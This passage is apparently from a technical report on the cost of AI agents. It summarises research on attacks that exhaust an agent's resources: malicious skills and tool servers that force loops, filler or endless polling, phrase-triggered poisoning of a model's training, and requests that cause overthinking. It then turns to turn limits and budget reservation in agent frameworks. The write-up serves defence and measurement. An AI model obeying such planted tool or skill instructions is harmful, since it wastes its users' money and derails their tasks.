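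The experiments used a simulator in which each question needed one tool and the tools returned prepared results. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and two coauthors, 2026) tested a similar trick in a working installation of OpenClaw, the framework from the *Agents of Chaos* experiments. The attack comes in a skill, a package of instructions and programs that users can install to teach an agent a new task. In the skill's instructions, the attacker claims that the data provider requires several rounds of verification, and the skill releases the data only after the agent has completed them.

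The latest version of the study compares attacked requests with comparable ordinary ones on three models. At the strongest of three settings, the median results were:

| Model | Input tokens, normal | Input tokens, attacked | Factor | Cost, normal | Cost, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 | 16.4 | $0.019 | $0.286 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 | 2.9 | $0.008 | $0.023 |
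| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 310,394 | 5.1 | $0.187 | $1.011 |

These factors are far below 658, partly because OpenClaw lets the agents run programs, so they wrote short scripts to generate the filler text instead of writing it all out. Gemini never needed more than 1,273 output tokens. DeepSeek started using scripts early, and its input tokens barely changed between the weakest and strongest settings. Most of the cost came from resending the agent's instructions and history with every call, which a script can't avoid.

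The costs in the table are upper limits because the researchers counted cached input at full price. In the attacked runs, about 91% of Gemini's input and 95% of Claude's came from the cache. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the attack would multiply Claude's input cost by about 3.1 instead of 5.1. The factor for Gemini would stay near 16 because its normal requests were just as heavily cached.

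At the strongest setting, Claude never returned the expected result. It filled its context window, compacted the history and kept working, so the failed request would have cost its user about a dollar. This was the most expensive run in the table, but a failed run is easier to notice than one that succeeds.

A tool can also waste an agent's tokens without requesting filler, by leading it into a loop. In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) placed a malicious tool server alongside normal ones so that tool calls that each looked reasonable formed a loop. They report that agents used up to 142 times as many tokens and sometimes did worse at their tasks.

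*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) gives a simple example of how tools can form such a cycle. A database tool's description tells the agent to refresh the session after connecting, supposedly to check the connection. But refreshing invalidates the connection, so the agent's query fails. The agent then writes a new program, follows the same instructions and fails again. In the tested setup, the host automatically asks for a new program after each failure. The older method of calling tools one at a time lets a person step in between attempts.

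*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo et al., 2026) showed that an attack can work even if the tool's reports are accurate. The attacker is a customer of a company that offers an agent for a fixed subscription and lets customers add tools. The attacker adds a tool that reports whether a background job, such as a staff directory update, has finished. The attacker then gives the agent an ordinary task and asks it to confirm that the update is complete before stopping. If other people keep changing the directory, the update never finishes, and the agent keeps checking after it has completed the task.

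The attack needs both the tool and the request. In one test with Qwen3.8, the agent completed the original task in four calls and never used the added tool. With the attacker's request but no new updates, it made five calls, one of them a status check. With continuous updates, it made 40 calls, 36 of them status checks, and stopped only at the 40-turn limit. When the updates stopped after ten changes, the agent finished normally after 37 calls.

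This is the polling problem described earlier, in which every check requires a model call, except that here an attacker arranged it. It is hard to detect because the tool works as described. Five security scanners flagged none of the 22 tools the researchers gave them, and the best research method flagged only six. The attacker doesn't control the updates, though, and the researchers simulated them. On a quiet system, the same request adds only one extra call.

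### Longer steps

Researchers were making models write too much before agents were common. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024) assumes an attacker who can interfere with a model's training and make it write endlessly whenever a certain phrase appears. In one test, a small Llama 2 model normally wrote 133 tokens but produced 16,384 when the phrase was present. The paper extends the attack to agents that run code, operate a computer or shop online, making them get stuck when the phrase appears. Few attackers can train the model that a victim uses, so the risk is greater for people who download modified models from strangers.

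Later attacks need only a request. *Crabs* (2025) describes a method for generating such requests automatically, without access to the model's internals, and reports that they increased response times more than 250-fold. *ThinkTrap* (Li, 2026) reports that a single request can set off extremely long reasoning. Such attacks take almost no resources to launch and still work under strict limits on the number of requests. *NaturalSloth* (Chen, Li and colleagues) finds that an ordinary-looking request for an impractical and pointless task can be enough, so specially optimized text is often unnecessary.

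A cap on output limits the damage from each reply. A reply of 16,384 output tokens costs about 33 cents on Opus 5.5. But if the agent keeps the reply in its history, resending it in another 24 calls without caching adds about $1.57, nearly five times the cost of writing it.

Some attacks can make an agent's steps longer or more numerous. *OTora* describes planted text that makes an agent reason longer or use more tools while still completing its task correctly. The attack mainly slows the agent, so a user waiting for the answer would notice a delay rather than a mistake.

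### Why the amplification factors can't be ranked

A reader who sees factors of 658, 142, 94 and 16 might conclude that the first attack is the most dangerous. But the studies divide different things by different baselines:

| Study | Highest factor | What it counts | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Max Tokens* | 658 | Output tokens per question | The same questions with an unmodified tool server, 87 tokens on average |
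| Lee and colleagues | 142 | Tokens | Not stated in the abstract |
| Yu and colleagues | 94 | Requests to other software | The original task without the added tool and request, 29 requests |
| Dong and Lu | 16 | Input tokens per request | A comparable ordinary request in the same installation, 13,337 tokens |

A small baseline produces a large factor. On the collection where Mistral Large reached 658, Seed-32B wrote 90,298 tokens under attack, over 50% more than Mistral's 57,255. Its factor was only 95 because it normally wrote 950 tokens, compared with Mistral's 87. In the OpenClaw tests, Gemini had the largest factor, but its attacked request cost less than a third as much as Claude's.

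The factor depends on the baseline, even within one experiment. One OverServe test had 40 calls, which is 10 times as many as the original task (four calls) and 8 times as many as the same tool and request on a quiet system (five calls). The factor of 8 is better for measuring the effect of the continuous updates, while the factor of 10 describes the whole attack.

Many factors also depend on the limits the researchers set. On one benchmark of office tasks, two models went from 2 calls to 120, a factor of 60, but 120 was the maximum number of steps allowed. With a limit of 240, the factor might have been 120, and with a limit of 20 it could have been no higher than about 10. The small Llama 2 model's 16,384 tokens also looks like a limit, since the figure is an exact power of two and recurs in several tests. Results like these show that an attack can reach the limit, but not how much it would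 have used without one.

Headline factors usually describe the most extreme case. OverServe's factor of 94 comes from Claude Sonnet 5 on one benchmark, where the agent's requests rose from 29 to about 2,720. An agent can make several requests in one turn, so the number of model calls didn't necessarily rise by the same factor. On the five benchmarks of business tasks, the average factor for the same model was about 4. The average for all four models was about 10, calculated as a geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme values.

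The best comparison of attacks is a test by Yu and colleagues, who ran four attacks on the same two tasks and two models, with the same limit of 40 turns. With continuous updates, OverServe multiplied the number of calls by 7 to 10. An attack called LoopTrap multiplied it by 2.5 to 10, and the other two by less than 2. The turn limit capped the increase at a factor of about 10, so if two attacks reached the cap, the test can't show which was stronger. Yu and colleagues also adapted the rival attacks to their own setup, which may have weakened them.

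The study of malicious tools whose output stays in the history reports a factor of 14,293, far higher than any of these, but it also can't be interpreted without its baseline. An owner deciding how much to spend on protection will find the extra dollars per request and the number of requests an attacker can affect more useful than any factor.

### How practical the attacks are

Most of these attacks take little effort to carry out. An attacker can prepare a message once and send it many times, and the requests in NaturalSloth require no technical skill. Preparing a malicious tool takes more work. Zhou and colleagues used a search program to refine the wording of their tool server, on a machine with eight powerful graphics processors. But a version written by hand, without the search, still made the models write 33,000 to 71,000 tokens per question. It succeeded less often, usually in 50%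 to 65% of runs.

Access is a bigger obstacle, because a malicious tool has no effect until somebody installs it and the agent chooses to use it. Dong and Lu list several ways to get a skill onto a victim's machine, including publishing it in OpenClaw's public registry, where others can install it with one command, and tampering with software that a legitimate skill depends on. OverServe's attacker needs a customer account and a provider that accepts tools from customers. By contrast, the stranger in *Agents of Chaos* who kept two agents talking needed only a chat account.

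The attacker also needs somebody else to pay. A customer who makes an agent loop on a pay-per-use account mostly wastes their own money. On a flat subscription, the customer's usage allowance usually limits the provider's loss. An attacker who supplies a malicious tool avoids this problem because the tool's users pay the bill.

Each attacked request has added little cost in tests so far. The attacked Claude request cost at most 82 cents more than a normal one, so an attacker would need about 61,000 of them to match the $50,000 that the accounting agent lost by accident. The attack in *Beyond Max Tokens* cost an estimated $2 per question, so it would take about 25,000 questions. A single company would probably notice long before that. An attack through a popular skill could spread the same total loss across thousands of users, each of whom might see only a slightly higher bill.

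The studies tested agents under different limits. In *Breaking Agents*, a looping agent stopped when it reached the maximum number of repetitions, but the attack still ruined the task. OverServe's agents ran under limits that the researchers set for each benchmark. Zhou and colleagues also tested caps on tokens and tool calls. These limited consumption, but for most models the attack still succeeded in most runs and used up much of what the cap allowed. Dong and Lu kept OpenClaw's default provider settings but turned off scheduled runs to protect their own budget. Scheduled runs could multiply the damage by repeating an expensive request while nobody is watching.

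The strongest evidence that ordinary users can exhaust the resources of real agent software concerns memory and disk space rather than tokens. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues built AgentDoS, a program that searches for requests that make an agent use up its machine's resources. They tested 20 popular open-source agent applications in their default configurations and found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of them. An attacker needs only to send messages, as any user can. The search cost an average of $44 in model calls per application.

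AgentDoS first works out whether an application deletes each piece of data after one reply, at the end of the session, or never. If the application deletes the data after each reply, an attacker has to exhaust the machine with a single request, such as one to load the same huge file a thousand times. Otherwise the attacker can send many smaller requests and let the data pile up.

One application limited each session to about ten messages and each download to 30 seconds, or roughly 300 megabytes. But it never deleted the downloaded files, and an attacker could open a new session at any time. The researchers used a 10-gigabyte disk when an application didn't specify its needs, and 34 such downloads would fill it even if every session obeyed its limits. A larger disk would only delay this. A cap on spending wouldn't help much either, because a short request to download a file uses few tokens.

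The researchers reported all 36 flaws to the developers. Fifteen have entries in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities, all for the applications AutoGPT, AgentScope and SuperAGI. A confirmed flaw is better evidence of practical risk than a factor from a simulator, because the software is already in use. But the researchers ran their own copies of the software on the minimum recommended hardware, and a company might have more capacity or a separate limit on disk use.

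None of these studies reports an attack by anyone other than researchers. The closest incident described earlier is the attempt by DN42's members to waste an agent's tokens. A successful attack like the one in *Beyond Max Tokens* might go unreported, because the victim gets a correct answer and would have to examine the agent's tool calls to find out why it cost so much.

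## Limits on turns, depth and time in agent frameworks

A limit on run length protects against both accidents and attacks, because the host stops the run regardless of what kept it going. Most agent frameworks offer such a limit, but they count different things. A limit of 25 can allow 25 model calls in one framework and only 12 in another. Several frameworks set no limit by default.

The table lists the main setting in each framework and the version or year that the entry describes. The company LangChain makes LangGraph and LangChain. Microsoft makes AutoGen and its successor, Agent Framework. Amazon makes Strands, and Google makes ADK (Agent Development Kit).

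| Framework | Setting | What it counts | Default | Scope | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, 2026 | `recursion_limit` | Graph steps | 25 or 1,000 (see below) | One run of one graph | Error |
| LangChain agents, 2026 | `runLimit` | Model calls or tool calls | No limit | One run of one agent | Final message or error |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.6.0 | `max_turns` | Model calls | 10 | One run, including handoffs | Error or prepared answer |
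| AutoGen, 2025 | `max_turns` | Agents' contributions to a group chat | No limit | One run of one group | Chat ends and gives the reason |
| Microsoft Agent Framework, 2025 | `max_iterations` | Workflow steps | 100 | One workflow | Error |
| CrewAI, 2025 | `max_iter` | An agent's attempts at a task | 20 | One agent on one task | Agent gives its best answer |
| Google ADK, 2025 | `max_llm_calls` | Model calls | 500 | One run, including agents that take over | Error |
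| AWS Strands, 2025 | `max_handoffs` | Handoffs in a group of agents | 20 | The whole group | Result marked as failed |
| Claude Agent SDK, 2026 | `max_turns` | Turns that use a tool | No limit | The main agent's run | Result marked as an error |
| Codex subagents, early 2026 | `max_depth`, `max_threads` | Levels of subagents, agents open at once | 1 and 6 | The whole session | No new subagent starts |

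The rows for 2025 may be out of date, because these frameworks change quickly. LangGraph had 41 full releases between January 12 and November 20, 2026, according to the version history in LangChain's *langgraph 1.2.24* (2026).

LangGraph's default limit is hard to determine. LangChain's *recursion_limit* gives a default of 25 for the library underneath LangGraph, but according to LangGraph's own guide in early 2026, the default rose to 1,000 in version 1.0.6. Since March 2025, administrators have also been able to change the default through an environment variable, a setting on the machine that runs the program. The same code can therefore have different limits on two machines, so it is safer to set the limit in the code.

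### What counts as a step

A LangGraph program is a graph of nodes, each of which may call a model, run tools or run other ordinary code. LangGraph runs the graph in rounds called supersteps and limits the number of supersteps. Nodes that run in parallel share a superstep.

In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a thread on LangChain's forum, the developer nirgi was confused that an agent with a limit of 50 had made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls without an error. Another user, pawel-twardziak, found in the source code that each model call takes one step, and so does each round of tool calls, regardless of how many tools run in it. The 60 tool calls probably fell into 16 rounds, so the run took about 34 steps.

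A run with N model calls takes one step to start, N steps for the calls and N−1 for the rounds of tools between them, for a total of 2N. A limit of 50 thus allows 25 model calls, and a limit of 25 allows 12. Code that the developer attaches before or after each model call can add steps of its own. For example, if a check before every call and a log entry after it each add a step, each call uses four steps instead of two, and the limit of 50 allows only 12 calls instead of 25.

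LangChain's add-ons for limiting calls are easier to predict because they count model calls or individual tool calls directly. The forum answer recommends using them for normal control, with limits such as 15 model calls and 60 tool calls, and setting the step limit to 200 in case something goes wrong. This is sensible as long as the add-ons stay in place, because the step limit alone allows 100 model calls.

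In OpenAI's Agents SDK, `max_turns` counts model calls, although OpenAI's guide also uses "turn" for a whole run. Tessl, which hosts documentation for software packages, lists a default of 10 for version 0.6.0 of the SDK. Because a handoff doesn't end the run, a triage agent and a billing agent that keep handing a customer back and forth share the same limit of ten calls.

Two AutoGen runs with the same turn limit can have very different costs. AutoGen counts each agent's contribution to the chat as a turn. If the developer lets agents use tools several times before they reply, ten turns can take 50 model calls or more. The count also returns to zero when an application runs the same group again, although the group keeps its history. With the starting context and growth from the earlier example, the first ten calls send 42,500 input tokens and the next ten send 92,500.

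### What each kind of limit misses

A limit on handoffs, such as the one in Strands, stops agents from endlessly passing a customer among themselves. It doesn't stop an agent that keeps calling a broken tool, as the accounting agent did, because that agent never hands anything off.

A depth limit caps the length of a chain of delegations. Synaptic, a small agent framework, lets subagents start further subagents up to a default depth of three. At that depth, a request for another subagent returns an error. The parent agent receives the error as a tool result and can work around it.

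Like a hop count, a depth limit doesn't restrict how many agents work at the same level. Bubble's *Infinite recursion protection* describes a similar limit in Bubble, a platform for building web applications. The limit caps how many times in a row workflows can schedule themselves or one another, so a workflow that schedules 1,000 others at once adds only one level.

Codex limits both the depth of subagents and the number of agents open at once. The second limit keeps a lead agent from running hundreds of subagents at the same time, but a new one can start whenever an old one closes. The 826 child tasks that Cross reported could have stayed within both default limits if all were on the first level and no more than six were open at a time. Limiting the total would require a separate count of subagents started.

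Time limits depend on when the host checks the clock. The forum answer to nirgi includes a 30-second deadline that the host checks just before each model call. If a tool starts 29 seconds into the run and takes an hour, the run lasts more than an hour. A deadline therefore works best with a timeout on each tool, which OpenAI's SDK offers, and one on each model call.

A deadline also doesn't limit how much agents can do before it passes. At the accounting agent's average pace, even a strict 30-second deadline would have allowed more than $400 of spending.

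CrewAI lets developers limit the number of requests an agent makes per minute. Once an agent reaches the limit, CrewAI waits for the next minute and continues, so the limit slows a runaway loop without ending it. At ten requests per minute, an agent can still make 14,400 requests a day. If each request sends 10,000 uncached input tokens, those tokens cost $576 a day on Opus 5.5.

Slowing a loop can still help because it gives people time to notice it. A limit of ten per minute on all of the accounting agent's paid calls would have allowed only 600 in the hour. At the same average price, those calls would have cost about $2,000 instead of $50,000.

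### A two-agent chat with and without a limit

In AutoGen, two lines of code are enough to start a chat between a writer and a reviewer:

```python
chat = RoundRobinGroupChat([writer, reviewer])
await chat.run(task="Write a slogan for a bicycle shop.")
```

The agents take turns in a fixed order, and nothing here ends the chat. If the reviewer replies that the slogan is finished, the host simply calls the writer again. Developers often add a closing phrase:

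```python
chat = RoundRobinGroupChat(
    [writer, reviewer],
    termination_condition=TextMentionTermination("APPROVE"),
)
```

The chat now stops when a message contains "APPROVE". Like the rule in Microsoft's sample chat, this can end the chat too early or not at all. The match is case-sensitive, so "Approved" doesn't count. An attacker who can add text to what the reviewer reads could also tell it to avoid the word.

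A more unusual phrase would prevent most early stops, but the reviewer could still fail to write it, so the phrase isn't an effective bound. The following version has one:

```python
chat = RoundRobinGroupChat(
    [writer, reviewer],
    termination_condition=TextMentionTermination("APPROVE")
    | TimeoutTermination(300),
    max_turns=10,
)
```

The vertical bar means "or", so the chat stops after the phrase or after 300 seconds, whichever comes first, and it can't go beyond ten turns. The phrase ends most chats before they reach that limit. AutoGen checks the time only between messages, so a call that hangs needs its own timeout.

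The way a developer combines stop conditions also matters. AutoGen has a condition that stops a chat after a set number of messages. If a developer uses "&" (and) to join it to the condition that looks for an approval phrase, the chat stops only once both hold. If the reviewer agent never approves, the chat runs forever, even though the code appears at a glance to limit the number of messages.

LangGraph's equivalent of the first version has two nodes, each with an arrow to the other. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* gives this as its example of an infinite loop, which LangGraph stops with an error at the step limit. LangChain advises developers to look for an accidental cycle, but says a complex graph may reach the default limit naturally and need a higher one. The page's sample code raised the limit to 100 in August 2025 and to 1,000 in a later version.

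If agents are stuck in a cycle, raising the limit only makes the failure more expensive. If each step makes one model call, a limit of 1,000 steps allows the same loss of about $1,007 as in the earlier example.

### Limits inside other limits

Suppose an outer agent may take 10 turns, and on each turn it delegates once to a middle agent that may take 25. The middle agent in turn delegates once per turn to an inner agent, which may also take 25. If every run uses its full allowance, the totals are:

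```
Outer agent:     1 run  × 10 turns =    10
Middle agent:   10 runs × 25 turns =   250
Inner agent:   250 runs × 25 turns = 6,250
Total                                6,510
```

No agent has exceeded its limit. A developer who looks only at the outer agent would expect ten turns, with 42,500 input tokens costing about 17 cents on Opus 5.5 without caching. If every agent has the same starting context and growth, the whole tree sends about 52 million input tokens, which cost about $208 without caching or $28 with it.

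Liu's cost limit, the number of steps times the price of the most expensive call, still works here if the price of a call includes everything it sets off. At Liu's price of one cent per model call, each run of the inner agent costs up to 25 cents. Each of the middle agent's turns then costs up to 26 cents, one for its own model call and 25 for the inner run, so a full middle run costs up to $6.50. Each outer turn costs up to $6.51, and ten of them cost up to $65.10, or one cent for each of the 6,510 turns.

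Parallel delegation increases the total further. If the outer and middle agents each delegate to four agents per turn, there can be 40 middle runs with 1,000 turns and 4,000 inner runs with 100,000 turns. The total is then 101,010 turns, even though no run exceeds its limit. Automatic retries can also increase the total, because a host that repeats each failed delegation up to three times can start four runs where the developer planned for one.

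Turn limits can multiply across nested agents when the agents don't share a count. In OpenAI's SDK, agents connected by handoffs share one, but an agent used as a tool starts its own run, with a default limit of ten turns. Three levels of such agents can take 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 turns. In Google's ADK, agents that take over the conversation share a limit of 500 model calls, while an agent wrapped as a tool starts a new run with its own limit.

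CrewAI starts a new count whenever one agent delegates a task to another. AutoGen and Microsoft's Agent Framework start a new one for a group or workflow nested inside another. In the Claude Agent SDK, subagents' turns don't use up the main agent's limit. Agents in a Strands group share one count of handoffs, but it excludes the turns each agent takes between handoffs. Codex applies its two limits to the whole session, but neither is a limit on turns.

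In LangGraph's code, each running graph compares its own step number with its own limit, so a parent that has already taken 20 steps can still call a subgraph that takes 25. Users have received conflicting advice about this. One developer asked the forum, in *How do subgraphs and recursion_limit interact?*, whether a graph and the subgraphs it calls share a limit. An answer to valtahomes, in *How to cap tool and sub-agent calls in DeepAgents?*, incorrectly states that the limit covers the parent graph and all its subgraphs together.

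A better solution in the same answer is to count subagents explicitly. Its examples limit the parent to 20 steps and two subagent calls, and each subagent to 6 steps. This allows at most 20 + 2 × 6 = 32 steps in total, provided that the subagents can't delegate further.

The host has to update such a count before it starts a subagent. If four subagents start in the same step and the host updates the count only after they return, all four can pass the check even when only one place is left.

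A deeper tree needs a single turn limit that all its agents share. If the host allowed 200 turns for the whole tree, the three agents above would stop at 200 instead of 6,510, regardless of how they divided the work. But one subagent can use up the shared limit and leave the outer agent no turns to write the answer. The host can prevent this by reserving a few turns for the outer agent and giving each subagent a smaller limit within the shared one.

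### What happens when a run reaches its limit

The simplest response to reaching a limit is to raise an error, but this can discard useful work. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer using OpenAI's SDK describes reaching the turn limit and losing the last tool result, although the agent had apparently finished part of the task. The developer's code caught the error and tried one more round of tool calls, which produced the same error.

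OpenAI's SDK lets developers replace the error with a prepared answer, such as a request to narrow the question. This spares the user an error message but doesn't recover the unfinished work. In a proposed change to the SDK, thomas-lab-openai suggests giving the agent one final turn with its tools switched off. The agent then has to write an answer from what it has already found, which takes one extra model call. CrewAI takes a similar approach when it makes an agent give its best answer.

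LangGraph lets a node read the number of steps left from a value called *RemainingSteps*, so an agent can start writing its answer before it hits the limit. If the host saves the state after each step, a developer can also recover the messages after an error and resume the run. The forum answer to nirgi shows a run that stops at 50 steps and then continues with a limit of 200. The step count restarts when the run resumes from the saved state, so the whole run can take about 250 steps. If a host resumed automatically after every error, there would be no effective limit on the total number of steps.

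A similar problem can arise when a parent agent retries a subagent. In *Gracefully handling GraphRecursionError from subgraphs so the parent agent can retry*, a developer wants the parent to try again with different parameters after its subagent reaches the limit. This may help if the original request was too broad. But if the subagent was stuck in a loop, each retry lets it run up to the full limit again, so the parent needs a limit on retries too.

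LangChain's add-ons can end a run cleanly instead of raising an error. The forum answer recommends this partly because other software can then still treat the run as completed. But this can mislead the software's owner. If a subagent stops halfway through checking a set of contracts, its parent may report that all the contracts are fine. The host should pass on a separate status showing that the run reached its limit, as Bhardwaj and colleagues do with "halt", so that the parent doesn't have to infer this from the subagent's text.

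### Choosing the number

Low limits interrupt legitimate work, as they did for the developer who lost the tool result. Another developer reports in *React agent on Langgraph platform and agent chat ui production issues* that an agent with several tools and web search kept hitting LangGraph's default limit. Complaints like these explain why framework developers are under pressure to raise the defaults, but they don't show how often low limits cause trouble, since people whose runs finish normally have little reason to post.

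According to a forum answer in *How much can I customize LLM calls in createDeepAgent()?*, the JavaScript version of Deep Agents, LangChain's toolkit for agents that plan and delegate, has a default limit of 10,000 steps. At two steps per model call, this allows 5,000 calls. Deep Agents summarizes the history once it reaches 170,000 tokens, so the calls in a long run might average about 85,000 input tokens. At that average, a run that reached the limit would cost roughly $1,700 on Opus 5.5 without caching, or around $100 with it. The limit would eventually end a loop, but most owners would want to know about the problem much sooner.

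One of LangChain's settings also has a minimum of 25. According to LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR*, a lower value would break valid runs, so the software rejects it and uses the next available setting or the default. An owner who enters 10 as a precaution may therefore get a limit of 25 or more. Stopping with an error message would be safer, because the owner would know that the software had rejected the number.

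Low limits can also push developers toward nesting. Cloudflare's service for long automated workflows isn't an agent framework, but it involves the same choice. *Workflows step limit increased to 25,000 steps per instance* (2026) announced that paid workflows could take 10,000 steps by default, up from 1,024, with an option to go up to 25,000. Cloudflare said this would let customers run longer jobs without the added complexity of recursive or child workflows. Under the old limit, a job of 5,000 steps needed at least five workflows, each with its own count. In this case, raising the limit may have made the total easier to control, because one count could cover the whole job.

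Some software calculates a turn limit for each task. Bernstein, a program that coordinates coding agents, bases the limit on the task's complexity, the model's speed and the time allowed, according to Bernstein's *Explicit max_turns on task create*. Complex tasks get more turns. Fast models also get more turns than slow ones in the same amount of time, which helps them use the time available but lets them spend more if they get stuck. Developers can override the calculation when they know how many turns a type of task usually needs.

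Records of past runs are a good basis for that decision. Suppose an owner has records of 1,000 successful runs. Most took about 25 model calls, 990 finished within 60, and the longest took 90. At the growth rate from the earlier example, a run that reaches a limit of 60 costs $4.02 in input on Opus 5.5 without caching, and one that reaches a limit of 90 costs $8.73. The higher limit lets the ten longest runs finish but adds $4.71 to the cost of each runaway run. All the recorded runs would finish within 90 calls, so raising the limit to 1,000 wouldn't help any of them, and a runaway run could then cost over a hundred times as much as it would with a limit of 90.

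The extra $4.71 is probably worth paying for an internal research agent that ten employees use. It is harder to justify for the online shop's public agent, because an attacker could start a thousand conversations and raise the loss by $4,710. The records also can't include runs that an earlier limit cut short, so an owner who has always used a limit of 60 won't know how many tasks would have finished in 70.

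For occasional long jobs, the host can save the state at the lower limit and ask a person whether to continue. A compiler project like Carlini's, with about 2,000 sessions, would need either a very high limit or a series of approvals. Approvals work only if somebody is available to give them and checks what the agent has done since the last one, because approving every request without checking in effect removes the limit.

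## Budgets in tokens and money

An agent can stay within its turn limit and still spend far more than its owner expected, because one turn may cost a cent and the next a dollar. A budget limits the tokens or money that a run, an agent or an account may use. Tokens are easier to count because the host needs no price list. Money is the better unit if agents use several models or paid tools, since their prices vary widely.

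Products use words like "limit" and "budget" for settings that do very different things. Suppose an owner enters $100:

| Setting | What happens at $100 | The most the owner can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | The host refuses further calls | $100, if the host reserves money before each call |
| Alert | The owner gets a message and the work continues | No maximum |
| Daily rate limit | Calls wait until the next day | $100 a day for as long as the run lasts |
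| Automatic refill | The provider charges the owner's card and the work continues | No maximum, unless the refills have a cap |

A prepaid balance stops limiting spending once automatic refills are switched on. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, paid for Claude coding sessions from a token wallet that automatically added $1,000 whenever it ran out. At dinner one weekend, he looked at a usage dashboard and found that the current session had cost $1,000. Many of Maxio's employees have spending limits and need approval to exceed them, but Jenkins had no limit. This wasn't a runaway loop, because he was still directing the work by phone, but it shows how automatic refills remove the moment when an owner would otherwise notice the spending.

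### Why checking the balance is not enough

Suppose ten agents share a budget of $10, and each is about to make a call that costs $3. Each agent checks the balance before any of the others has recorded its spending, so each sees $10 and makes its call. Every check was correct at the time, but together the agents spend $30. Model calls can take many seconds, so other agents have plenty of time to check the balance before a call's cost is recorded.

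The host can prevent it by reserving the money before the call. The first reservation leaves $7, the next leaves $4 and the third leaves $1, so the host refuses the other seven agents. In Python, the host's code might look like this:

```python
async with lock:
    if balance < max_cost:
        raise BudgetExceeded
    balance -= max_cost

cost = await call_model()

async with lock:
    balance += max_cost - cost
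```

The lock lets only one agent at a time check and reduce the balance. Without it, two agents could still read the same $10. After the call, the host returns any unspent money to the balance. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for running agents, also distinguishes a reservation from a preliminary check, which sets nothing aside.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) measured the difference with three agents running at once on Claude Haiku 4.5. They shared a cap of $0.00060, and each call cost $0.00023. When the agents checked a shared balance without reserving, all three went ahead and spent $0.00069 in total, exceeding the cap in all 30 trials. With a lock and a reservation of $0.00031 per call, only one agent went ahead and no trial exceeded the cap. The trials were nearly identical by design, so they show how the fault works but don't measure how often it occurs.

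The reservation also led the host to refuse work that the budget could have covered. After the first call settled, $0.00037 was left, enough to reserve a second. A host can use more of its budget if it makes agents wait for unspent reserved money to be released instead of refusing them immediately.

The host reserves the most a call could cost, which it can calculate by counting the input tokens before sending them and setting a maximum for the output. A call to Opus 5.5 with 50,000 uncached input tokens and up to 16,000 output tokens could cost $0.20 + $0.32 = $0.52. If the model writes only 500 tokens, the call costs $0.21 and the host releases the other $0.31.

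Khan's default method estimated input tokens from text length and reserved four to six times the actual cost. Counting tokens exactly brought the reserved amount close to the actual cost but added roughly one to two seconds per call. Khan also warns that a cap on output may not cover the hidden reasoning that providers bill for, so a host may need a separate limit on reasoning.

Some budget tools check spending only after each call. In another of Khan's tests, a retry loop ran under a cap of two cents. The budget feature of LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards calls to different providers, and a callback that tracked spending both went over the cap in all 30 runs because they let through the call that crossed it. The excess is at most one call with a single agent, but it can be ten calls with ten agents working at the same time. Reserving budget before each call kept every run within the cap,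 and for a single agent a four-line Python counter did this as well as Khan's much larger program.

A lost reply can also cause agents to exceed their budget. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give the example of two agents that may each make one payment. Agent B makes its payment. Agent A sends a payment request but gets no reply, so the host assumes that the request failed and refunds A's allowance. B uses the refund to make another payment, and then A's original request goes through. The agents have now made three payments on a budget for two.

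Waiting longer before the refund makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Zhu and Wang therefore keep an uncertain charge reserved until the service that carries out the action confirms whether it happened. If confirmation never comes, the owner loses the use of that money. This is the safer mistake because total spending still can't exceed the budget.

### One grant for each task

Reserving money keeps spending within a budget, but an agent can get around a budget that resets with every retry. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to prevent this. Before a run starts, the host loads a fixed graph of tasks. For a shoe return, the tasks might be to find the order, check the return period and issue the refund. Each task has a list of permitted tools and a test for completion. The agent can change its plan within a task but can't add tasks, because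 each new task would bring a new budget.

The host opens a task once it has checked for itself, without relying on the agent's report, that the tasks it depends on are complete. In the shoe example, it would look up the refund in the shop's own records. Each task then gets one grant of tokens, which the agent can't renew by retrying, restarting or changing its name.

The size of the grant comes from records of normal runs. The researchers first calculate how many tokens each recorded task needed to have available. A task can need far more tokens than it uses, because the host reserves the maximum for every call. Suppose a task made three calls that used 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens, and the host had to reserve 20,000 for the last one. The task used 12,000 tokens but needed a grant of 3,000 + 4,000 + 20,000 = 27,000.

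The host uses these records to estimate a token budget that would be enough for nearly any normal task. It then grants the task 2% more than the larger of that estimate and the maximum its first call could use. If the estimate is 40,000 tokens and the first call could use up to 25,000, the grant is 40,800.

Every model call then goes through four steps:

1. **Reserve.** The host sets aside the call's input tokens plus its maximum output.
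2. **Dispatch.** The host records that it is sending the call, then sends it. If the outcome is unclear, the tokens stay reserved.
3. **Settle.** The host charges the tokens actually used and returns the rest to the task, even if the call failed.
4. **Release.** The host checks the result before passing it to the agent.

The host keeps a ledger in which every token in the overall cap H belongs to exactly one of five accounts:

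H = settled + in flight + granted + unallocated + recovery

With a cap of one million tokens, the ledger might develop like this:

| | Settled | In flight | Granted | Unallocated | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Task receives its grant | 0 | 0 | 40,800 | 859,200 | 100,000 |
| Host reserves the first call | 0 | 25,000 | 15,800 | 859,200 | 100,000 |
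| Call uses 9,000 tokens | 9,000 | 0 | 31,800 | 859,200 | 100,000 |
| A recovery call uses 12,000 | 21,000 | 0 | 31,800 | 859,200 | 88,000 |

Every row adds up to one million. Tokens move between accounts, but no step creates new ones, so settled spending can't exceed the cap.

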